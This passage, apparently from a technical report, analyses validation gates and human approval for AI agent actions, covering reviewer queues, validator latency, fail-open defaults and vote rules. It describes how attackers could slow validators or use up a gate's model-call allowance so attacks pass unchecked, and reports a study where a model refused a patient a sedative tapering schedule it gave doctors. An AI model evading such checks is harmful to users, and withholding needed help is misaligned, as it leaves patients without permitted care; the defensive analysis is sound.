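Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make people read approval prompts closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. This last difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. The data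 are self-reported, and awareness may not be what caused the difference.

### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have faced alert fatigue for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert that the doctor can usually override. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

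Clinicians are often right to override an alert. At one academic medical centre in the review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who override false alarms automatically may overlook the true ones.

The centre withdrew its system and introduced more selective criteria, which reduced alerts by 75%, to 12 per admission. Even if all the removed alerts were insignificant, about two-thirds of the remaining ones would be too.

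Another approach is to sort alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but only 1.3% of the successful ones, so the hospital could have dropped them and still stopped almost as many prescriptions. It doesn't follow that calling an alert mandatory makes doctors obey it, because the levels also covered different problems.

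Alerts can also depend on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for people whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 37% of 2,361 cases, far below the usual rate. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who already had such a drug on record, but only 4% for the rest. Some doctors probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. Reviewers should use such context, though earlier use does not prove that the drug is safe.

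### Reviewing the plan or each step

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users have opinions about that. When users are asked to approve a single command mid-task, they have to work out what it is for.

The difference suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they detect danger 13 times as well in them. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single commands deserve approval. The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that people engage with plans. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky command as a reason. A user can correct the first three problems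 by reading a plan, provided that the agent then follows it.

The agent may not follow an approved plan. In the invoice scenario, a plan to send the auditor summary totals would deserve approval, and the hidden instructions would take effect only afterwards. Plan approval therefore works best when an automatic validator compares each later action with the plan and refers any departure to the user. Even then, a plan to "remove unused branches" would not help, because it doesn't specify which branches the agent will delete. Before an irreversible step like this, the user needs to see the final list of branches.

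### The reviewer's queue

An agent that needs a person's verdict has to wait for it. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ requests an hour on average, and λ arrive. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution), the mean time from arrival to verdict is

1 / (μ − λ) hours

With a capacity of 60 reviews an hour, the results are:

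| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a verdict | Mean number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

A review takes one minute on average. A 14% rise in arrivals, from 50 to 57 an hour, more than triples the total time for waiting and review, because a reviewer with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog after each busy spell. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. Agents often send requests in bursts, which makes the delays longer than the formula predicts.

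Long queues give reviewers an incentive to be careless. At 57 requests an hour, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each instead of a minute cuts the mean wait for a decision from 20 minutes to 57 seconds. If a second reviewer shared the queue and both spent a minute on each request, the mean wait would be about 1.3 minutes, but each would be idle more than half the time, which an employer may regard as waste.

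Better requests can also lengthen the queue. If the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues were averages, a reviewer could handle about 221 short prompts an hour, but only 108 prompts that state the combined effect. If 100 prompts arrived each hour, the mean time to a verdict would rise from 30 seconds to about 7 minutes.

Sending people fewer requests is therefore usually better than making them review faster. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If requests fell in the same proportion, from 57 to about 6 an hour, a reviewer taking a minute per request would return a verdict in 67 seconds on average. The reviewer would also have time to investigate the difficult cases, but would never see the harmful actions that auto mode wrongly allowed.

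### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
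- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Under this article alone, a bank could let a model refuse loans automatically if competent staff monitored it and could reverse its refusals. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law exempts some uses in policing, migration and border control from this requirement.

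A company could technically comply with much of this by using a reviewer who approves everything. The requirement to keep people aware of automation bias is meant to prevent that, but the developers in the survey who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely. A more convincing test would be to insert known bad decisions, as Anthropic did, and measure how many the reviewers stop.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using high-risk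 systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent. Systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model that a bank starts using in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 if its design does not change significantly.

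## What checking costs in time

A bank can usually spend a minute reviewing a loan refusal without harming the applicant, but a car moving at 30 m/s covers 1.8 km in that minute. The *latency budget* is the longest a check can take before the delay does harm or makes the decision useless. It is shorter than the time until the deadline, because the system also needs time to collect information, choose an action and carry it out.

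### How long a decision can wait

In a moving vehicle, delay costs distance. In the earlier braking example, a car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needed *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. If it holds its speed for *t* seconds while the validator reaches a verdict, the distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

For the car in that example, moving at 30 m/s, the second term is 75 m. The switching check that Jäger and colleagues timed took 0.028 ms on average, which would add less than a millimetre. A language model that took two seconds to run a check would add 60 m.

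Auto GCAS, the F-16's recovery system, is meant to take over less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, so a two-second check at that point would finish too late.

In trading, checks must also keep up with the volume of orders. Knight Capital's faulty servers made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A validator that took 8 ms per order and handled one order at a time could check only about 125 a second. A dozen validators running in parallel could keep up, but they would need to share a running total to enforce any limit on all orders combined.

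Mobile networks have explicit time limits. O-RAN is a set of specifications for building networks with equipment and control software from different companies. According to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026), its "near-real-time" programs work on a scale of about 10 ms to 1 second, and proposed programs inside the radio equipment would respond in less than 10 ms. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision-making software in network control, adds that this time must also cover collecting measurements, communicating and carrying out the command. In *xAppGen* (2026), a program that divides capacity between groups of users took roughly 250 to 420 ms per cycle on a test network. The slowest cycles would leave 580 ms for a check if the limit were one second, and 80 ms if it were half a second.

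In medicine, how long a check can take depends on the patient. A repeat prescription can wait for a pharmacist, but a drug for someone whose heart has stopped can't. Under its rules, the home-care robot has two minutes to call for help after a smoke alarm and four after a fall. Any check on the call has to finish within that time.

Software agents leave more time for checks because they are slow themselves. Zheng and colleagues put one turn of a language model at 2 to 10 seconds, and Uchibeke estimates that tools take from 200 ms to several seconds to run. A user is unlikely to notice another 50 ms, but a two-second check on every action would add more than three minutes to a task with 100 actions.

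### Measured delays

In the table, half of the checks finish within the median time, 95% within the 95th percentile, and 99% within the 99th percentile.

| Validator | Method | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Text patterns and policies | 8.3 ms | 14.7 ms | 23.1 ms | Local deployment |
| Open Agent Passport, online | Simple rules | 53–54 ms | 62–63 ms | 71–77 ms | Cloudflare's servers, excluding the journey to them |
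| Open Agent Passport, local | Simple rules | 174 ms | 243 ms | 358 ms | Local machine |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Small trained model | 26.8 ms (mean) | – | – | Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor |
| Parallax, first tier | Written rules | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | Local program |
| Parallax, second tier | Patterns and a small classifier | 1,947 ms | 2,335 ms | 2,638 ms | Local program |
| Parallax, third tier | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,089 ms | 3,379 ms | 4,781 ms | Over the internet |
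| ActPlane | Rules in the Linux kernel | 1.9% added to the whole run | – | – | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the machines and workloads differ. Much of the time is spent on steps other than evaluating the action. Of the 53 ms that the Open Agent Passport takes online, Uchibeke attributes about 15 ms to applying the policy. Finding the agent's passport takes 20 ms, signing the verdict 10 ms and handling the web request 8 ms. The local version avoids the network but is slower because it runs a separate Python process.

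*Parallax* also attributes its second tier's 1,947 ms to start-up overhead. The way the system loads its classifier adds about 1.9 seconds to each action, and a planned change should reduce this to less than 50 ms. This forecast is plausible because classifiers of this type typically take 10 to 50 ms on an ordinary processor.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 68 recorded tool actions with and without ActPlane. With 32 rules loaded, opening a file took about 7 microseconds, twelve times as long as usual. The whole run took only 1.9% longer because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model. Building the Linux kernel, which starts programs and opens files almost continuously, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100.

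No rule matched an action in any of those runs, so the figures exclude the time an agent loses after a block, which can exceed the time spent on checks. Wen and colleagues found that their web agent took 2.86 seconds on average for each action, about as long as 107 checks by PolicyGuard-4B. If each wrongful block makes the agent produce one more action, wrongful blocks add more time than the checks when the false positive rate is above about 0.9%. PolicyGuard-4B's false positive rate on its benchmark was about 1.5%.

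Larger models are slower and not necessarily more accurate. On the same benchmark, PolicyGuard-4B took 22.5 ms per case. A general model with 70 billion parameters was about as accurate but took 305 ms, and Claude Sonnet 4 took 1,238 ms.

How long an ethical check takes at the gate depends on how much of the work is done beforehand. Cano and colleagues' fairness shields planned 100 decisions in advance, which took about a second, so the gate only has to look up the current counts. The humanoid robot that pointed people towards the right button compared its options about once a second, which would be too slow for a car. Neither figure is the delay for a single verdict. A language model acting as a moral judge should take about as long as it does for other questions of similar length, so Parallax's two seconds is a reasonable first guess.

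### Why the slowest cases matter more than the average

Sending every action to a language model would be slow and expensive, so designers often build a *cascade*, in which quick checks decide the clear cases and pass the rest to later checks. *Parallax* describes a cascade with four tiers. The first applies written rules. The second runs 37 text patterns and a small classifier at the same time, and either can block the action. If the classifier flags a possible attack without high confidence, the third tier, a language model, evaluates the action without access to the conversation. The fourth tier is the user.

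In a test that sent 280 harmful actions straight to the gate, as if an attacker already controlled the agent, the default settings stopped 277 and blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. This result overstates the gate's performance, because the developer had already closed gaps in the rules that earlier runs revealed. Stricter settings stopped all 280 harmful actions but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

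Let *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the average times of the first three tiers, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of all actions that reach the second and third. If actions go through the tiers in order, then

expected delay = *t*₀ + *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂

Suppose that 10% of actions reach the classifier and 2% reach the language model. With Parallax's medians as typical times, and 1 ms for the rules, the expected delay is

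1 + 0.10 × 1,947 + 0.02 × 2,089 ≈ 237 ms

The 2% that reach the language model wait about 4 seconds, 17 times the average. (A rule can also send an action directly to the language model, in which case it skips the classifier and waits about 2 seconds.)

| Design | Mean delay | Delay for the slowest 2% | Actions that wait over 1 second | Language model calls per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
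| Tiers in order, as measured | 237 ms | 4.0 s | 10% | 20 |
| Tiers in order, classifier reduced to 50 ms | 48 ms | 2.1 s | 2% | 20 |
| Classifier and language model start together | 199 ms | 2.1 s | 10% | 100 |

A deadline applies to each decision separately, so a system with a low average checking time can still miss deadlines. In the first design, the mean is well below one second, but one action in ten would miss a one-second deadline. Repairing the classifier cuts the mean by 80%, but one action in 50 would still be late. A controller that made ten decisions a second would then miss a deadline every five seconds on average. A software agent has no such deadline, but over 50 actions there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the language model and makes the user wait.

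Check times also vary around the typical figure within each tier. One in 20 of Parallax's language model checks took more than 3.4 seconds, and one in 100 took more than 4.8 seconds. Even Aegis, with a median of 8.3 ms, would often miss a 10 ms deadline, since its 95th percentile is 14.7 ms.

The slow cases are also more likely to be harmful than the fast ones. Parallax's written rules settled only 43 of the 280 attacks, and the language model had to settle 73. Skipping the slow checks to meet a deadline would therefore remove protection against the cases most likely to be harmful.

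### Ways to save time

A gate can save time by storing its verdicts and reusing them when the same request comes back, though new requests still take the full time. Reuse is safe only if nothing the verdict depended on has changed. Under the payment policy with the $1,000 daily limit, the agent's $400 payment to the paper supplier passes at 9:10. By noon the agent has spent $850, so a second identical payment should fail, but a gate that compared only the requests would allow it. Storing the day's total with each verdict fixes this, but the total changes after every payment, so the gate would almost never find a match. Aegis, designed by Yuan and colleagues, avoids this problem by storing each policy in a ready-to-run form and applying it afresh to every call.

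Running several validators at once is no less safe than running them in order, but it is more expensive. In the third design in the table, it cuts the longest wait by almost half but makes the gate call the language model five times as often. By default, Parallax allows 100 such calls a day, which would cover 5,000 actions if the tiers ran in order but only 1,000 if they started together.

Running the check alongside the action itself is riskier. If each takes two seconds, starting them together saves two seconds, but the gate must then hold back the action's effects until the verdict arrives. An agent can draft an email or calculate a refund during the check, provided that the gate controls whether the email is sent and the refund is paid. Even reading a web page can do harm, because the request can carry a stolen password in its address, and a verdict to block it is useless once the request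 has been sent.

Another option is to do the slow work in advance. In O-RAN, a slower controller can send policies to the near-real-time one, which then acts within them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping fast safety checks near the control loop and moving slower analysis elsewhere. In its example, a network has 100 blocks of radio capacity to divide among urgent traffic, ordinary mobile data and simple connected devices. A learned controller that favours total throughput proposes 15, 75 and 10. The check finds a 7.8 ms delay for urgent traffic, above the 6 ms limit, and changes the split to 30, 60 and 10.

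Engineers can spend weeks choosing the 6 ms limit, and comparing a measurement with it then takes almost no time. But the limit reflects only what they knew when they chose it. Approving an agent's plan in advance has the same weakness.

A validator can also start checking text while the model is still producing it. With a chatbot, this lets the user begin reading at once, but the user may read something harmful before the validator recognises it. Holding back the most recent 50 words reduces that risk but delays the reply by the time the model takes to produce them. An agent's command cannot run until it is complete, so checking it early saves less time, and an early verdict may be wrong. For example, a git command that deletes branches from a server deletes nothing if it ends with `--dry-run`, an option that only shows what would happen.

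Wen and colleagues had PolicyGuard-4B predict, from an agent's first few steps in longer tasks, whether the agent would break a rule. Accuracy fell from 91% after one step to 82% after five. They suggest that the first step often reveals what the agent intends, such as searching for a forbidden product, and that later harmless steps obscure the signal.

Finally, if the system can undo an action, it can act first and check later. By default, Parallax keeps the last 100 snapshots taken before destructive steps, for up to 30 days. An agent that took ten such steps a minute would reach that limit in ten minutes, so a later check would have to finish before the snapshot it might need was deleted. The user must order the restoration, so someone also has to notice the damage. Noticing damage takes time in networks too. *SoK* distinguishes the acknowledgement of a command from a later change in the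 network's measurements, so confirming that the service works requires a separate check of the outcome.

### When no verdict arrives

Validators can crash, lose their connection or take too long, so a gate needs a time limit and a default verdict for when the limit passes. For most software agents, the sensible default is to block the action (fail closed), because a deletion or payment can usually wait. *Parallax* blocks an action whenever a tier fails or the connection to the language model times out. The Open Agent Passport also blocks calls when its authorisation service is unavailable. Operators can set it to allow calls instead (fail open) during development or migration, and the log records this.

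Human review needs a time limit too. Parallax gives the user five minutes by default and then blocks the action. Aegis also waits up to five minutes, with the agent paused. It checks for an answer every two seconds, so even an instant approval can take two seconds to reach the agent. In the earlier queue model, with 57 requests an hour, about 78% of requests would take longer than five minutes. The gate would therefore block most requests, whether they were good or bad.

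Failing closed is dangerous when doing nothing causes harm. If a validator crashes while the care robot is trying to call an ambulance, and the call is blocked, the resident could die. A gate that blocked every order from a trading firm would stop a faulty program from buying more shares, but it would also stop the firm from selling the ones it had bought by mistake. A car needs a command at every moment, so a gate that receives no verdict has to apply the brakes or use another verified fallback. Auto GCAS, by contrast, can stay off when a subsystem it needs has failed, because the pilot can normally still fly the aircraft.

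Failing open avoids these harms but lets actions through unchecked. If *s* is the share of harmful actions whose checks time out, the gate's false negative rate becomes

FNR + (1 − FNR) × *s*

A validator that misses 4% of the harmful actions it checks would miss 8.8% if 5% of those checks timed out and the actions went ahead. An attacker who can slow the validator down, for example by sending it too many requests or very large ones, could make nearly all of its checks time out. Yuan and colleagues protect Aegis against this by limiting each agent to 100 requests a minute. Aegis also extracts at most 10,000 pieces of text from a call and treats any call containing more as suspicious.

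Parallax has a daily allowance of language model calls. According to *Parallax*, the system remains safe using only its first two tiers when the allowance runs out. But the language model made the decision on about a quarter of the attacks in the test. If the gate allowed actions that needed the model's decision once the allowance was gone, an attacker could use up the calls and then send the real attack. If it blocked them, the attacker could stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

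The choice of default depends on the relative costs. With *L* and *B* again as the costs of a harmful action and a wrong block, and *q* as the share of timed-out actions that are harmful, blocking is better when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

The value of *q* is probably higher than the share of harmful actions overall, because doubtful cases take longest to check and attackers can deliberately cause delays. *L* and *B* vary so much between actions that a single default rarely suits the whole system. A home robot could block an unchecked purchase but allow an unchecked emergency call, and a radio controller could keep the last capacity split that passed its checks. If an allow verdict arrives after the time limit, the agent should propose the action again rather than have the gate release the original, because the situation may have changed.

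## Combining the verdicts into one decision

When a gate has several validators, one may allow a decision that another blocks, but the gate can carry out only one verdict. The designer must therefore decide which validators examine each decision and what happens when they disagree. Sharma (2026), at the network equipment maker Ericsson, proposed a points system for this in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*.

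### Ericsson's points system

The design, called Guard Rail Validation, scores each proposed change to a mobile network on six dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one network element) | 4 (whole network) | 1.0 |
| Type of action | 0 (reading data) | 4 (shutdown) | 1.0 |
| Service affected | 1 (simple connected devices) | 4 (emergency calls) | 1.5 |
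| Agent's autonomy | 0 (only advises) | 2 (acts alone) | 1.0 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) | 2 (irreversible) | 1.0 |
| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) | 2 (for example, repeated reversals) | 1.5 |

The total can reach 21 and determines how the gate checks the change:

- Below 5, the change runs at once and the gate only logs it.
- From 5, the gate compares the change with the network operator's limits, such as a maximum transmission power.
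- From 9, one independent validator decides.
- From 13, three validators vote. Two must agree to the change, or all three if it affects emergency calls.

In Sharma's example, an agent saves energy by switching off idle cells, the areas that individual radio units cover. It proposes to switch off a cell that has no traffic but is the only one in its area that can carry emergency calls. The change affects one element (1), deactivates it (3), involves emergency calls (4), comes from an agent that acts alone (2), takes some time to reverse (1) and fits the normal pattern (0):

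1 + 3 + 1.5 × 4 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 13

A vote needs at least three validators. For example, a rule-based validator approves shutting down a cell because nobody is using it. A learned validator rejects the shutdown because the area would lose its emergency coverage, and a third rejects it because coverage would fall below the agreed minimum, so the gate blocks the change.

A slightly lower weight could reverse the outcome. If the operator sets the service weight to 1.4 instead of 1.5, the total falls to 12.6 and only one validator decides. If the gate selects the rule-based validator, the cell shuts down. The total also falls below 13 if someone classifies the shutdown as immediately reversible. The requirement for a unanimous vote on emergency services doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to changes that score at least 13.

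A rule could require a vote on every change to emergency coverage, whatever its score. The design already overrides the score in the opposite direction by always treating reading data as low risk.

The fallbacks weaken the protection further. If one of the three validators fails to answer in the emergency case, a unanimous vote is impossible, and the rules, read literally, send the decision to a single validator, even if the other two have already objected. If no validator differs enough from the agent to count as independent, the gate only compares the change with the operator's limits. If the operator never set a limit for switching off cells, the change passes with a note in the log.

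Elsewhere, Sharma requires the gate to escalate any change scoring 9 or more when no validators are available. The two instructions conflict, so two operators could follow the same paper and build gates that behave in opposite ways. A lighter version for fast network control is stricter on this point, because it refers any change not on its permitted list to the full gate.

Sharma acknowledges that the design has not been tested empirically. The paper matches known attacks to the features meant to stop them, but it gives no error rates or measured delays. Sharma recommends running the gate in logging-only mode first, because small changes in the weights can move decisions between levels.

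### Weighted sums and vetoes

Sharma uses a weighted sum to choose the type of check. A gate can also use a weighted sum to reach its final verdict, but then a good result on one check can offset a bad result on another.

Suppose the bank's refusal of the applicant with a ten-month gap in her salary scores 1 each for format, permission and technical safety, but 0 for its effect on women. The bank gives the ethical check the largest weight, 0.4, and each technical check 0.2. The total is 0.6, so a gate that allows anything scoring at least 0.6 lets the refusal through, because passing the three technical checks offsets failing the ethical one.

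The bank could raise the pass mark. Besanson (2026) shows in *One Gate Is Not Enough* that a decision that fails one check can still pass if and only if the mark is no higher than the largest total the other checks can reach. Here that total is 0.8, which a decision gets if it fails only on format. With a pass mark above 0.8, any failed check blocks the decision, so the weights no longer affect the outcome when each check can only pass or fail.

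Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a weighted sum on file changes proposed by a coding agent. One detector looked for changes outside the permitted area, one for passwords and one for weakened tests. The weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the blocking threshold of 0.6 matched an example in a vendor's documentation. The weighted sum allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, because no detector could reach 0.6 alone. It blocked only seven changes, each of which set off two detectors. When any one detector could block a change, all 63 were blocked, along with 2 of 87 harmless changes.

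With a lower threshold, the weighted sum gave the same verdicts as the veto, including the two wrong refusals. Another company's AI model then wrote more cases without seeing the detectors, and both gates let through 35 of the 79 harmful changes in that set. The detectors were not meant to catch some of these. The test suggests that vetoes prevent one kind of mistake but cannot replace a missing detector.

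*MAS-Guard* (2026), a system for groups of agents, always applies the strictest verdict any validator returns. A block outranks a request for the user's approval, which outranks feedback to the agent. *Epi-Logic* (2026) proposes combining a weighted sum for evidence that comes in degrees with separate vetoes for violations that nothing should offset.

### How vetoes add up false positives

Each validator with a veto adds its own false alarms. If *n* validators each wrongly block a share *f* of acceptable decisions, and their mistakes are independent, the gate wrongly blocks

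1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With five validators and a false positive rate of 2% each, the gate blocks 9.6% of acceptable decisions. Adding an ethical validator that wrongly blocks 10% raises this to about 19%.

Voting reduces false alarms but lets more harmful decisions through. Suppose each of three validators misses 20% of harmful decisions and wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable ones, again independently of the others.

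| Rule | Harmful decisions allowed | Acceptable decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One validator decides | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Validators that share mistakes, as language models often do, would allow more harmful decisions than the last two rows suggest.

Independence also matters when policies return probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues have each policy return a probability of violation and combine the results with the same kind of formula. If ten policies each return 5%, the combined probability is 40%. That is right if the ten risks are unrelated, but if all ten policies are reacting to the same outside address in an email, the true probability may be close to 5%.

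### When the validators want different things

Vetoes work when doing nothing is acceptable, but they can leave a loan applicant without an answer. A fairness shield might block the refusal while an affordability check blocks the loan because the applicant could not make the repayments.

Escalation is probably the best verdict here, because a loan officer could look for a third option, such as a smaller loan. A fixed priority would also settle the conflict, but if affordability always came first, the shield could never correct a disparity that affordability checks produce. Always putting fairness first may lead the bank to lend to people who cannot repay, which harms the people the shield was meant to protect.

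Fixed priorities work better when the order is easy to defend and there is no time to consult anyone. Under Calinescu and colleagues' rules for the home-care robot, a smoke alarm overrides a resident's refusal of help. When two agents propose contradictory changes to the same equipment, Sharma uses an ordered list to choose between them. The more critical service takes priority, followed by the more urgent action, the agent with the better record, the operator's own rules and finally the earlier request.

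A modify verdict creates a different problem, because it changes the decision that the other validators examined. Besanson studied this in simulated purchasing. In a simplified case, an agent orders 100 parts at a recorded price of $5, but the correct price is $8 and the budget is $600. If the budget check runs first, it calculates a cost of $500 and approves the order. Another validator then corrects the price, which raises the cost to $800 and puts the order over budget. If the price correction runs first, the budget check calculates a cost of $800 and reduces the order to 75 parts.

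Besanson systematically tested 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets and found that the order of the two corrections changed the result in 86. Fixing the order in advance and rerunning every check on the final version solves this problem for the two corrections Besanson studied. With three or more, however, each correction could trigger another and the gate might never finish.

### The probability at which to block

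So far the validators have mostly answered yes or no. If a validator estimates the probability *p* that a decision is harmful, the gate needs a threshold. With *B* and *L* again as the costs of a wrong block and a harmful action, the comparison is the same as for checks that time out. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this threshold. It can be right to block a decision that is probably harmless, such as a large card payment that is slightly suspicious. With *B* at $10, the thresholds are:

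| Loss if a harmful decision runs | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 50% |
| $100 | 9.1% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% |
| $100,000 | 0.01% |

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses 5. Compared with making no loan, *B* is 1 and *L* is 5, so the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds 1/6, or 17%. If the bank counts the missed profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from approving, *B* becomes 2, the threshold rises to 29%, and the bank makes too many bad loans.

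The formula also needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the decisions a validator rates at 5% must turn out to be harmful. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, states this condition. (For costs of 1 and 5, it gives a threshold of 1/5, whereas Elkan's formula gives 1/6.) Calibration is very hard to confirm for rare harms. If 30,000 similar decisions included no harmful ones, a designer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 0.01%. When the possible loss is $100,000, the designer would do better to require approval every time than to trust such an estimate.

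The same calculation can include escalation to a human reviewer. *CASEL* (2026) proposes intervening when the expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost of the intervention. Suppose *B* is $10, *L* is $1,000, and a human review costs $5 and stops 80% of harmful decisions without refusing any good ones. On average, allowing the decision then costs $1,000*p*, reviewing it costs $5 + $200*p*, and blocking it costs $10(1 − *p*). Allowing is cheapest when *p* is below about 0.6%, reviewing is cheapest between 0.6% and 2.4%, and blocking is cheapest above 2.4%.

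If the reviewer stops only half of the harmful decisions, review is never the option with the lowest expected loss. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore recommends a threshold that depends on the reviewer's workload, to allow for approval fatigue.

### Harms without an agreed price

The threshold works only if someone can compare the two costs. Elkan notes that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. But they still have to be measured on the same scale, and people disagree about how much unfair treatment is as bad as an hour's delay.

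One response is to show how much the verdict depends on the weight given to each type of error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual waiting-list order or depart from it. The two possible errors are wrongly keeping to the order and wrongly departing from it, and the study tests seven ratios between their weights, from 0.1 to 9. Depending on the ratio, the system needs to be between 10% and 91% sure that the usual order is better before it keeps to it. Publishing the whole range lets others see which decisions depend on a disputed weighting.

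Another response is to set a separate limit on the probability of serious harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that requires both a low expected loss and a low probability of a large loss. Suppose the limits are an expected loss of $10 and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $10. An action with a 1% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of $5, so it passes the first test but fails the second.

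The second test still puts an implicit price on harm. If a wrong block costs $10 and the gate tolerates a 0.1% chance of serious harm, its designer is pricing that harm at about $10,000. Treating the harm as infinitely costly would lower the threshold to zero, so the gate would block nearly every decision, since nearly all carry some chance of causing it. An absolute veto is more practical when it applies to something the gate can observe. For example, a bank can bar the use of an applicant's sex in its model without estimating a probability or setting a price.

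### When blocking does the harm

*B* is usually small for an unnecessary deletion. In medicine, a wrong block can leave someone without treatment, so *B* may be larger than *L*. If withholding a drug from a patient who needs it is nine times as bad as giving it to a patient it harms, the gate should block only when the probability of harm exceeds 90%. Even that threshold assumes that a correct block does no harm, although the patient may still need a different drug.

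Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. According to Penn Medicine, doctors dropped the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The delays were an exception among the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, most of which found that alerts helped.

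Language models can withhold help even without a gate. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who takes a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, and has ten days of pills left but a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five answers, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

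Across five models, answers to patients left out more than answers to doctors, but the average difference was small, at 0.38 on a four-point scale, or 0.22 when scored by a separate AI judge. Gringras chose cases where caution and need conflict, and the two versions of each question differed in more than who was asking. The scoring is also uncertain, since one method marked 551 answers as harmful omissions and the AI judge's scores showed no harmful omission in 477 of them.

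A gate that examines only proposed actions cannot detect omissions, which is a serious limit in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested AI recommendations on specialist consultations, found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Catching omissions requires a separate check on what the system should have proposed.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two kinds of threshold for situations where every option is risky. An absolute threshold allows only actions with at least a fixed chance of avoiding danger, such as 80%. If the best available action has a 75% chance, the gate blocks everything, so it needs a further rule to take the safest option. A relative threshold compares each action with the best one. If the gate accepts anything at least 0.6 times as safe as the best action, it allows actions with a chance of avoiding danger as low as 45%. A relative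 threshold always leaves an option, but it may permit one much more dangerous than necessary.

### Testing the whole gate

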